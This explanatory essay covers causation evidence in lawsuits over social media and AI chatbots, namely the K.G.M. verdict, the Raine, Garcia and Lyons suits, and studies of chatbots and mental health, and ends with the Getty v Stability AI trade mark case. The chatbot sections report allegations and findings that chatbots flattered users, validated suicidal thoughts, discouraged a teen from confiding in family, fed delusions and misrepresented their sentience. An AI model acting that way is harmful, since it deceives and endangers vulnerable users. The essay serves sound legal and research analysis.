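The closest case a jury has decided concerned social media, not a chatbot. K.G.M., a young woman from California, said she became addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child and that the platforms contributed to her anxiety and depression. She sued for negligence and negligent failure to warn. Her suit was a bellwether, a test case that a court tries first to show both sides what thousands of similar claims may be worth.

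Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied summary judgment to Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok's owner ByteDance on 5 November 2025, in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025). Her ruling indicates how much evidence of causation a claimant needs to reach a jury in California.

To show general causation, K.G.M. relied on an expert, Dr Bagot, who thought that design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll could cause the kinds of mental harm K.G.M. described. She also thought that Snapchat's features, including filters that alter a user's appearance, raised the risk of anxiety, eating disorders and compulsive use. The companies argued that this testimony was inadmissible, but Kuhl had already decided that the jury could hear it.

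The evidence on specific causation was largely K.G.M.'s own testimony that autoplay had contributed to her addiction, TikTok's endless scrolling had disturbed her sleep, and social media had contributed to her anxiety and depression. Kuhl's reasoning about Snap was especially brief. Kuhl reasoned that K.G.M. had used Snapchat and an expert said its features could cause such harm, so a jury could conclude that they had harmed her.

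That is a low threshold. In suits over drugs and chemicals, courts usually expect an expert to consider other likely causes of the patient's condition and explain why the product is the probable one. Snap argued that K.G.M.'s records documented many other causes, and ByteDance argued that her mental health problems began before she used TikTok. Kuhl left both points to the jury, since later use might have worsened an existing illness.

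K.G.M. also had to show that a warning would have made a difference. The companies said that a warning would have gone unread, since neither she nor her mother had read the terms of service. Her expert replied that an effective warning would have to be large and prominent. Her mother testified that she learned of the dangers from a television programme long after her daughter started using the apps, and that had she known earlier, she "would have never given K.G.M. a phone". The judge thought this testimony was enough for a jury to consider, although such testimony is easy to give in hindsight.

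Much of the argument concerned the distinction between the apps' design and their content, which matters less for chatbots. Because of Section 230, K.G.M. had to blame the design, not the videos other people had posted. The companies said the two were inseparable because nobody scrolls through an empty feed. If Section 230 does not cover a chatbot's own words, the claimant may not have to separate them from the design.

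Snap and TikTok settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google as defendants. The defence relied on K.G.M.'s medical records and argued that abuse earlier in her life was the real explanation for her illness. On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found both companies liable by 10 votes to 2. (California requires nine of twelve jurors in a civil case.) It awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta ($4.2 million) and 30% to Google ($1.8 million).

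The jury could accept the defence's account of her childhood abuse and still find that the apps had made her worse. The verdict is strong evidence that a court can attribute a mental injury to software even when the injury has other causes. It is weaker evidence of how strong the proof was, because ten barely persuaded jurors would have voted the same way as ten who were certain.

### The test cases that followed

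MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that Judge Kuhl refused in June 2026 to overturn the addiction verdict against Meta and Google. Both companies are appealing, according to OpenClassActions' *Meta, YouTube Denied New Trial After $6M Addiction Verdict*.

The next claimant, a Florida minor identified as R.K.C., dropped his claims against Meta on 22 July 2026, days before jury selection, and received no payment from the company. Meta said that discovery had shown how little he used its service, according to Daily Journal's *Florida minor drops Meta claims days before bellwether trial* (2026). If that is right, his case failed at exposure, the first step of specific causation. But he had already reached confidential settlements with Google, TikTok and Snap. Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy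 not destiny* quotes lawyers who thought such results revealed more about tactics than about the thousands of pending claims.

In August a 15-year-old from New Jersey, P.M-Y., dropped her claims against Meta, Google and Snap. Insurance Journal's *Teen Drops Lawsuit Against Meta, Google and Snap Ahead of Trial* (2026) reports that TikTok had settled with her earlier and that the other three companies said they had paid her nothing. Meta said she had a significant mental health condition before she used social media, according to The Next Web's *New Jersey teen drops claims against Meta, Google, and Snap*. K.G.M. had faced the same objection and won, so an earlier illness does not decide a case by itself. It may matter much more when the records show little change after the claimant began using the product.

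Jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial began in late October. Meta settled during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Cases based on the same general evidence about addictive design have so far resulted in one large verdict, two withdrawals and several settlements on undisclosed terms. Differences between the claimants probably account for some of that variation.

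### Chatbot suits before any verdict

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first of the chatbot death cases to produce an important ruling. Megan Garcia alleged that her 14-year-old son became addicted to Character.AI's chatbot and that this led to his suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, 2025). Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, stress that the judge also kept the company's two founders in the case, along with Google, which Garcia accused of helping the company while knowing the dangers. The case settled in January 2026, before any expert had to defend Garcia's account of the death under cross-examination.

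*Raine v. OpenAI* is further along in that both sides have set out what they think caused the death. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to his parents' law firm, Edelson (2026), the complaint alleges that the GPT-4o model made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The parents also allege that it gave him practical help, and that he might have talked to his mother if the chatbot had not kept him talking to it.

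In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI attributed the death wholly or partly to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. The company said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that he had told the chatbot he had sought help from people around him who did not respond. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had evaded its safeguards and broken its terms of use. Each of these points can support either side. For example, the earlier thoughts suggest another cause, but they also suggest that he was the kind of user for whom an agreeable chatbot was dangerous.

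Most of the suits against OpenAI are now coordinated in one California proceeding. The state can assign a single judge to similar cases from different counties through a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding, or JCCP. OpenAI supported the request for coordination, while Adam's father opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026, in the San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), and paused the twelve cases until a coordination judge took over. The suits remain separate within JCCP 5431, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, so each claimant must still prove her own injury. They share discovery and rulings on common questions, which probably include general causation.

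In their memorandum in the coordination file, the claimants share a common theory that several chatbot features together foster dependence and reinforce distorted beliefs. These features are a memory that stores intimate details, human-sounding expressions of empathy, constant availability, a tendency to prolong conversations, and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users and flattering them. Like K.G.M.'s theory, this one is based on design choices that all users encountered. Experts on chatbots will fill Bagot's role, but whether the scientific evidence can support them is a separate question.

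The proceeding has grown quickly. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported about two dozen suits in July, when claimants' lawyers expected 50 or more and litigation that could last for years. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more that private claimants filed in October. By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 suits before him, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would leave the families with only negligence claims. No jury appears to have heard any of the 33 suits.

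A related case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, is in federal court. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. Soelberg's estate brought the federal case, while his mother's estate sued in state court, in a suit that is part of JCCP 5431. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause *Lyons* in favour of the state suit. He refused on 13 April 2026, as The Answer San Diego reports in *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

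Seeborg's ruling was procedural, but his reasons bear on causation. A failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and he thought the risk of users harming themselves might differ from the risk of their harming others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. The same conversations could therefore make OpenAI liable for one of the two deaths and not the other. Adams took no part in the conversations at issue, so her estate must trace the harm through her son's crime. His estate must deal with both that crime and the traditional rule about suicide. The April ruling decided only that the federal case could continue, and no decision on the merits seems to have followed.

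### What a complete chat log can prove

K.G.M. had to reconstruct years of scrolling from memory and company data, but a chatbot user leaves a dated transcript of what she said and what the system replied. The transcript establishes exposure, which seems to have been the weak point in R.K.C.'s case, and it can show whether a delusion appeared before or after the chatbot first endorsed it.

The transcripts also show what a company could have known. The Raines allege in their complaint that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. OpenAI counts more than 100 referrals to help in the same conversations. Some of those referrals are probably also among the 1,275 mentions, because a message that urges someone to call a crisis line may also mention suicide. A jury would have to read the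 exchanges in order, since a referral followed by an hour of encouragement means something different from one that ends the discussion.

Frequency can mislead in other ways. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, told KQED in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. The count shows how much the conversations dwelt on one idea, but not whether the chatbot gave Mathias a bleak interpretation of it or reflected one he already held. To decide that, a court would want the surrounding messages and evidence from people who knew him.

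A transcript doesn't show what would have happened if the chatbot had acted differently. That also depends on which failure the claimant alleges. If Adam's parents said only that ChatGPT should have referred him to a crisis line once more, OpenAI could reply that he had already ignored such messages. That history matters much less if they say ChatGPT should have ended the conversations or alerted an adult. But they would then need evidence of what the adult would have done, and OpenAI could argue that Adam would have turned to another chatbot or a website.

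The record also has gaps. People tell a chatbot things they conceal from their families, but they also exaggerate, invent characters and fail to mention arguments at home. Claimants may not have the whole record, either. Adams's estate alleges that OpenAI declined to hand over her son's full chat history, which the estate may have to obtain through discovery. Ayanian expects negligence and wrongful death claims of this kind to depend heavily on their individual facts, and complete logs seem likely to increase that dependence. They will make some claims much stronger than K.G.M.'s and show that others are weaker than they looked in a complaint.

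### How jurors divide the blame

A jury that finds a chatbot company liable may still reduce the award because of the user's own conduct, as OpenAI encourages juries to do with its "misuse" defence. Jurors may also blame the chatbot, which the law does not allow because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot pay damages.

In a November study, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people reassign the blame they first place on an AI system. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and gave each two of four stories about generative AI: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI system, and the system itself. The researchers then told them the system could not bear fault and asked them to divide it again among the other three.

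Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both stories, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system in at least one. Participants blamed the system in 97 of all 389 usable answers. When they could no longer blame the system, some of its share of the blame moved to the victim, the user or both in 71 of those 97 cases (73%), so the company took on the whole share in only a minority.

That figure overstates the problem if jurors were only scaling up the remaining shares. Suppose a juror in a suicide case assigns 50% of the fault to the company, 30% to the user and 20% to the chatbot, and the family's loss is $1 million. If the company absorbs the chatbot's share, it pays $700,000. If the juror instead scales up the other two shares in proportion, the company bears 62.5% of the fault and pays $625,000. The researchers found that in 26 of 95 answers (27%), more blame moved to victims or users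 than this proportional adjustment would give them. If our juror moved all of the chatbot's 20% to the user, the company would pay $500,000, or nothing in states that bar claimants who are half to blame.

Participants rarely adjusted their findings to avoid such results. In the last phase, the researchers explained the compensation rules and showed participants how much each division of fault would pay. Among those told of a rule with an all-or-nothing threshold, only 10 of 258 answers moved across the threshold, nine of them in the victim's favour.

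The participants decided alone, from short written stories, and none of the stories involved a mental injury. The victim and the user were also different people, whereas in a case like *Raine* the user is the victim, so any blame shifted from the chatbot to that person reduces what the family recovers. Real jurors would have months of messages to read and a grieving family in the courtroom, and might divide the fault quite differently.

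## What does research show about chatbots and mental health, and would it satisfy a court?

The claimants in the ChatGPT cases will need experts on general causation before any jury divides the blame. Nearly all the research those experts can cite dates from 2025 or 2026. In Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026), the forensic psychiatrist Joe Simpson predicts that expert witnesses will find it easy to describe symptoms and reach a diagnosis, but harder to establish causation because so little robust research exists.

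### What the experiments found

When researchers randomly assign people to different chatbots, the groups should otherwise be alike, so a later difference between them probably comes from the chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports an early trial of this kind, run at MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type or speak to it, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

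People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end of the study, even after the researchers allowed for how lonely and dependent they had been at the start. The regression coefficients were 0.03 for loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4, and 0.10 for dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants chose how long to talk, so this result, which claimants will want to cite, is only a correlation. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the questions registered in advance, which concerned the type of chatbot and the type of conversation. The randomised comparisons on those questions gave mixed results. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but less dependent. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, but there was no comparison group without a chatbot,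 so the fall could reflect the season. Even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, probably far less than many of the people in the lawsuits.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's personality. They adjusted a language model's internal activations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning that it expressed emotion, talked about itself and showed an interest in the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions every weekday. The warmer versions had no detectable effect on emotional health, a score that combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The estimate was precise enough to make an average effect larger than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction unlikely. (A shift of 0.1 would move a typical person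 from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile.)

However, the warmer versions made more people want the chatbot's company while enjoying it less, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues compare with the early stages of dependency. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal and emotional matters.

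Two trials measured how chatbot use affects people's social lives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal problems for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with none. Users of the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for the neutral version, but they spent no less time with other people. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations and led people to see others more often, but it did not significantly change their emotional state.

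A negligence claimant must show that a more careful version of the chatbot would not have harmed her, but Zhao and colleagues compared ChatGPT with no ChatGPT. Kirk's and Ibrahim's comparisons of chatbot designs come closer to testing this, and Ibrahim's is particularly relevant because the ChatGPT claimants blame sycophancy. The main weakness is the outcomes measured, since loneliness and dissatisfaction with one's friends are not psychiatric illnesses, and no ethics committee would approve a trial designed to cause one.

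### Did the illness come first?

The best-known evidence on diagnosable depression is *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), which analysed survey answers from 20,847 people. Among those who used AI at least daily, 32.0% had symptoms of at least moderate depression, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, income and similar differences, daily users had 1.29 times the odds of such symptoms.

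This result could appear if AI use made people depressed, or if depressed people used AI more because they sleep badly and have nobody to talk to at night. Epidemiologists call the second possibility reverse causation. Perlis and colleagues write that their results are "equally consistent" with reverse causation, or with neither explanation being true.

Some evidence suggests that the link between chatbot use and poor mental health partly reflects reverse causation, with people who are already unwell turning to chatbots. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* covers users of a chatbot built for mental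 health support. They screened positive for suicide risk at a higher rate than patients in ordinary outpatient care, and most who screened positive said they already had psychiatric treatment. The reason for using a chatbot also matters. In *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, overall use was not associated with depressive symptoms, but use for chat or companionship was slightly associated with them.

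Following people over time helps establish the order of events, provided they stay in the study. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, then tried to survey them again about a year later. It links sustained companionship with a chatbot to lower wellbeing, apparently because users had less contact with people. Only 439 answered the second survey. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, but an opposing expert would object that the outcomes of the other 743 are unknown.

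OpenAI's figures are much larger and even harder to interpret. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users (1,500 per million) have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% (700 per million) show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company warns that because these conversations are so rare, small changes in measurement can alter the figures a great deal, and that its detection system must accept some false positives to catch real cases.

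Even a perfect count would not show how many people ChatGPT had made worse. Some users would have been suicidal without it, and some now type what they once kept to themselves. If ChatGPT drove 300 of the 1,500 to plan a suicide and talked 300 other users out of one, the count would be the same as if it had affected nobody. To measure the effect, researchers would need the rate among similar people who did not use ChatGPT. The figures are better evidence of what OpenAI knew, since a company that counts suicidal users would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen them.

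### Clinics and chat logs

Psychosis is too rare to study in a trial of a thousand people, so researchers have searched hospital records. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, looked for mentions of AI in the notes of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 people whose chatbot use appeared to have set off or worsened psychosis. Raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them and had set off new symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy.

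Those 28 patients are 0.013% of the 215,712, but that percentage doesn't measure the risk of using a chatbot. Most of the patients may never have used one, and a doctor who didn't ask about chatbots would have had nothing to record. Bergson and colleagues say the figure agrees with OpenAI's estimates, but this is probably a coincidence, because they counted patients over more than three years while OpenAI counted users and messages in a week.

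Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than among psychotic patients whose chatbot use was harmless. Chatbots may be most dangerous as an illness begins, or people who are becoming psychotic may start talking to chatbots about it. Simpson calls this the "chicken-or-egg question" and expects it to be a company's first line of defence. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that the Vanderbilt data cannot settle it. A Danish search of nearly 54,000 patients' records found 38 patients whom chatbot use seemed to have harmed, mostly by worsening their delusions. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, the Danish team also stresses that it has not documented a direct causal link, and it found patients whose chatbot use may have helped them.

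Case reports give more detail about fewer people. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collects 185 accounts from users and people who knew them, and rates delusions as present in 102. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that such reports can suggest how a chatbot might worsen psychosis but cannot establish that it does.

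Chat logs are the best evidence on that mechanism. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed about 390,000 messages from conversations involving delusions. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs significantly better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. That counts against the defence that a chatbot only reflects what its user already believes. But the study did not randomly vary what the chatbots wrote, so the better fit does not by itself establish causation.

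*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chat logs from people who came forward because they believed they had been harmed. In every participant's logs, the chatbot professed romantic or close platonic feelings and misrepresented its sentience or abilities. Without logs from unharmed users, nobody can tell whether such messages are a warning sign or are common among them too.

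### How judges screen the experts

A judge decides whether an expert can present any of this research to the jury. The federal rule comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two children blamed their birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The US Supreme Court told trial judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable. They can ask whether the expert's theory has been tested and peer reviewed, how often the method gives wrong answers, and whether other scientists accept it. Since December 2023, the federal rules have expressly required whoever calls the expert to show that the opinion more likely than not meets the standard.

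California's courts judge expert testimony under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). A small maker of dental implants sought hundreds of millions of dollars in lost profits, a figure its expert based on a comparison with the largest firms in the industry. The state's Supreme Court held that judges must exclude opinions based on speculation or on material that cannot support them, but must not choose between competing opinions that are both reasonably founded. K.G.M.'s causation expert passed this test. *Sargon* will govern the 33 ChatGPT suits in San Francisco and *Daubert* will govern *Lyons*, so one court could allow an expert to testify against OpenAI while the other excludes the same expert.

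Courts often exclude experts' opinions for claiming more than the cited studies found. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court said that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. An expert who cited Zhao's experiment to say that ChatGPT causes major depression would leave such a gap, because the experiment found an effect on loneliness and none on emotional state.

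To argue from correlation to cause, experts usually use a list by Austin Bradford Hill, an English statistician who helped to link smoking with lung cancer. In a 1965 lecture he set out nine considerations: the strength of an association, its consistency across studies, its specificity, whether the cause came first, whether more exposure brought more disease, plausibility, coherence with other knowledge, experimental evidence, and analogy. He did not intend that meeting a set number of them would prove causation.

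The evidence that chatbots cause depression does poorly on most criteria for causation. The association is weak and inconsistent, and the Chinese adolescents' illness seems to have preceded their dependence. Heavier use is not clearly associated with more illness. In the survey by Perlis and colleagues, people who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher on a 27-point depression scale than people who never used it, but those who used it several times a day scored only 0.86 points higher. In Kirk's trial, attachment was highest with the moderately warm model and lower with the warmest.

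The case that chatbots contribute to harm is stronger for delusions in people already prone to them. The mechanism is plausible, the chat logs are consistent with it, and two hospital systems on different continents have reported similar patients, but researchers have not measured how often this happens. Courts disagree about how much that matters. In *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products* (2011), a federal appeals court allowed an expert to use Hill's considerations to link benzene to a leukaemia so rare that large studies of it were hardly possible. In the *Zoloft* litigation (2017), another appeals court upheld the exclusion of an expert who had applied them inconsistently in linking an antidepressant to heart defects in babies.

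At least in California, an expert could probably defend the opinion that a sycophantic chatbot can worsen a developing psychosis, based on the present evidence. The opinion that chatbots cause depression in ordinary users looks much harder to defend in any jurisdiction.

### From a population to one claimant

Even if better studies prove general causation, each claimant must still prove specific causation.

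Imagine 10,000 people who do not use chatbots, of whom 100 become depressed in a year. Among 10,000 otherwise similar users, 150 do. The relative risk (RR) is the rate among users divided by the rate among comparable non-users, here 1.5. About 100 of the 150 depressed users would have become ill anyway and 50 would not. If nothing else distinguishes them, the chance that the chatbot caused any one user's depression is 50 in 150, or 33%. The general formula is:

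probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

At a relative risk (RR) of 2, the probability that the exposure caused a given claimant's illness is exactly 50%, which is still not "more likely than not". A claimant who relies on statistics alone therefore needs an RR above 2, a threshold lawyers call a "doubling of risk". At an RR of 1.5, a company with ten million users could cause 50,000 cases of depression a year and defeat every claim based on statistics alone. Some legal systems have addressed this problem by awarding a share of the loss in proportion to the probability of causation.

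The published effects are well below the threshold. The raw figures from Perlis and colleagues, 32.0% and 25.9%, give an RR of 1.24 and a 19% probability of causation, even generously assuming that AI use explains the whole difference. (Their figure of 1.29 is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the RR when a condition is this common.) Kirk's strongest result, one extra person in 11, gives an RR of about 1.5. That effect is real and came from a randomised trial, but the chance that the chatbot's design caused the outcome in any given user who had it would be only about one in three.

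Some courts require plaintiffs to show a doubling of risk. When *Daubert* returned to the federal appeals court in 1995, the children lost because their experts could not show that Bendectin had more than doubled the risk of their birth defects. California is more lenient. A state appeals court held in *In re Lockheed Litigation Cases* (2004) that a judge cannot exclude a study just because its relative risk is below 2.

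### Why the formula can mislead

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued since the 1980s that the formula can understate causation, because it counts only extra cases. Suppose the chatbot also brought on depression six months early in 60 of the 100 users who would have become ill later that year anyway. It then harmed 110 of the 150, or 73%, although the RR is still 1.5. Those 60 could recover damages only for the extra six months of illness. The formula also leaves out people who were already depressed and got worse, since they aren't new cases. This omission is serious because most of the psychosis patients at Vanderbilt seem to have had existing symptoms that a chatbot amplified.

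Benefits hide harm in the same way. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* notes that a small proportion of AI companion users say the companion prevented a suicide attempt. If a chatbot made 50 people ill and kept 50 others well, the RR would be 1 and the formula would put the chance of causation at zero for everybody. So an average effect of zero, like the one Kirk and colleagues found for emotional health, is compatible with serious harm to a few people.

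An average RR may also be wrong for the person in court. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 users are prone to depression, and that without chatbots 20 of them and 80 of the others would become ill. If the chatbot triples the risk for the prone group and for no one else, 140 users become ill and the overall RR is 1.4, which gives a 29% probability of causation. A claimant from the prone group has an RR of 3 and a probability of 67%. The history of illness that companies cite as an alternative cause could then help her, if a study had looked at people like her.

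Her own records can change the figure further. At an RR of 1.5, the odds that the chatbot caused her illness are 1 to 2. If her chat log shows a pattern that is four times as likely when a chatbot has caused the illness as when it hasn't, the odds become 4 to 2, or a probability of 67%. One such pattern might be a delusion that first appears in the chatbot's messages and fades when she stops using it. A log showing that she already had the fully formed delusion when she started using the chatbot could lower the odds by the same factor. Nobody has measured how much more likely any such pattern is, so for now the "four times" would be an expert's judgement, and the other side would attack it as speculation.

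### The missing studies

Small trials cannot settle general causation for suicide because suicide is too rare. Suppose that 15 in every 100,000 comparable people die by suicide in a year and that using a chatbot raises the figure to 22.5, a relative risk of 1.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a study would need to follow more than half a million users and as many non-users for a year.

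Researchers need fewer participants if they start with people at high risk. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* proposes following adolescents with suicidal thoughts, for example from an inpatient unit, and measuring often enough to show whether chatbot use rises before or after a crisis. For psychosis, a case-control study would be quicker. It would compare the chat histories of newly diagnosed patients with those of similar people who stayed well, a comparison group that existing collections of logs lack.

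Researchers could also study the effects of changes to the products. Psychiatric Times reports that Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats in November 2025. Because the rule affected only minors, researchers could compare users just under and just over eighteen before and after that date. Companies also routinely test new versions on randomly chosen users. If a developer has compared a more flattering model with a less flattering one and counted the messages about self-harm in each group, it has already run a randomised experiment, far larger than a university could run, on the design that the claimants blame.

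Developers have the conversations and know who used which version, while hospitals and public registries have the records of diagnoses and deaths. No published study seems to have linked the two on a large scale, and privacy law makes that hard without each user's consent. Discovery in the San Francisco proceeding may reveal a company's internal experiments before such a study appears. But courts often keep such documents confidential, so the claimants' experts might have to rely on results that no other scientist had been able to review.

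## What evidence of harm do trade mark owners need when AI reproduces their marks?

A trade mark owner can win an infringement case without proving that anyone fell ill or lost money, because registration gives the owner the exclusive right to use the mark for particular goods and services. A trade mark is a sign, usually a name or logo, that shows buyers which business a product comes from. Proof of harm matters mainly when the owner complains of damage to a well-known brand or seeks a large sum of money.

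The leading AI case is Getty Images' suit against Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty licenses photographs and puts a grey watermark with its own name, or that of its iStock brand, on the copies it displays on its websites. Customers who pay get a copy without the watermark. Stable Diffusion was trained on pictures scraped from the web, including millions of Getty's, and some versions generated images with similar watermarks. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith decided the case in the High Court of Justice on 4 November 2025 (*Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, 2025).

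### Three routes to infringement

Section 10 of the UK's Trade Marks Act 1994 gives an owner three main ways to sue. Each requires the defendant to have used the sign in the UK, in the course of trade and without the owner's consent.

Suppose a rival agency sells stock photographs under the name GETTY IMAGES. Section 10(1) applies because the sign is identical to the mark and the goods or services are identical to those for which the mark is registered. The owner need not prove confusion, because the law presumes it unless the defendant shows otherwise. "Identical" allows for differences so small that an average consumer would miss them.

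If the rival calls itself Getti Image, the owner must use section 10(2), which covers similar signs on identical or similar goods but requires the owner to show a likelihood of confusion. The owner meets that test if a significant proportion of the relevant public would think the two businesses were the same or economically linked. A judge can reach that conclusion without hearing from any confused customers.

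If somebody sells cheap vodka under the Getty name, buyers may not be confused. Section 10(3) still protects a mark with a reputation in the UK, provided the defendant's sign brings the mark to mind and causes one of three injuries. Dilution weakens the mark's power to identify its owner's goods. Tarnishment makes the mark less attractive, for example by linking it with something sordid. Unfair advantage means the defendant profits from the mark's reputation, even if the owner is no worse off.

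Injury under section 10(3) is hard to prove. In *Intel v CPM* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice said that an owner who alleges dilution must show "a change in the economic behaviour" of its own typical customers, or a serious likelihood of one. An example would be customers who stopped buying Getty's licences because of the vodka. English courts now apply this requirement to all three injuries. They may deduce a change from probabilities and normal trade practice, but may not merely suppose one.

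### Did anyone in Britain see a watermark?

Getty had to prove that each version of the model had generated at least one image with a Getty Images watermark for a UK user, and at least one with an iStock watermark. One image was enough in each case because Stability had not argued that the problem was too small to matter. At the end of the trial, Stability argued that Getty could not prove even that.

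Getty had collected 26 watermarked pictures made by real users. None demonstrably came from the UK, but the judge accepted them as evidence about British users because nobody suggested that the model worked differently in different countries. She was stricter about model versions because Stability had trained them on differently filtered data. Only six of the pictures named a version. One of those, a picture of a steampunk musician, supposedly came from a later version, SD XL, but it was dated more than a month before SD XL's public release. It therefore showed only that a version still in development had produced a watermark.

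Stability's internal messages helped Getty's case on the early versions of Stable Diffusion. In July 2022, before the first release, a prompt engineer wrote that watermarks were appearing in perhaps one in every 20 to 25 architectural pictures. The messages helped less on SD XL, because they showed staff treating watermarks as a reason to delay its launch and removing watermarked pictures from its training data.

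### The charge that Getty contrived its evidence

Getty also ran experiments. Its expert, Professor Hany Farid, worked with its solicitors to feed the model four kinds of prompt:

- captions copied word for word from Getty's websites
- the same captions after ChatGPT had reworded them
- invented captions in the same style
- short prompts containing "news photo" or "vector art", phrases that seemed likely to bring out a watermark

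All four kinds produced watermarks in at least some early versions. Stability called the prompts contrived. Ms Varty, who chose or wrote many of them, agreed under cross-examination that she was interested only in getting watermarks, however ugly the picture. One prompt was a copied caption that few people would type into an image generator. It described Barack Obama and François Hollande reviewing troops, and included the date and an account of Hollande's schedule.

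Getty replied that some people would paste in its captions to get a similar picture without paying. To test this, the parties looked at 10,000 real users' prompts to two later versions of Stable Diffusion. Only one matched five or more words of a Getty caption, and it was "a flower in the middle of the desert", which anybody might write. Getty's own AI image service, whose users are already Getty subscribers, had about 15 such matches per 10,000 prompts. The judge concluded that Stable Diffusion's users behave differently from that service's users, and she disregarded the first three kinds of prompt.

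The judge accepted the fourth kind of evidence. One real user had asked for "vector art" of a factory and got iStock watermarks. Another had used the phrase "news photo" to generate a picture of Donald Trump in jail and got a Getty watermark, although that picture came from a version of the model outside the case. She inferred that somebody in Britain had used the same ordinary phrases with the versions in dispute.

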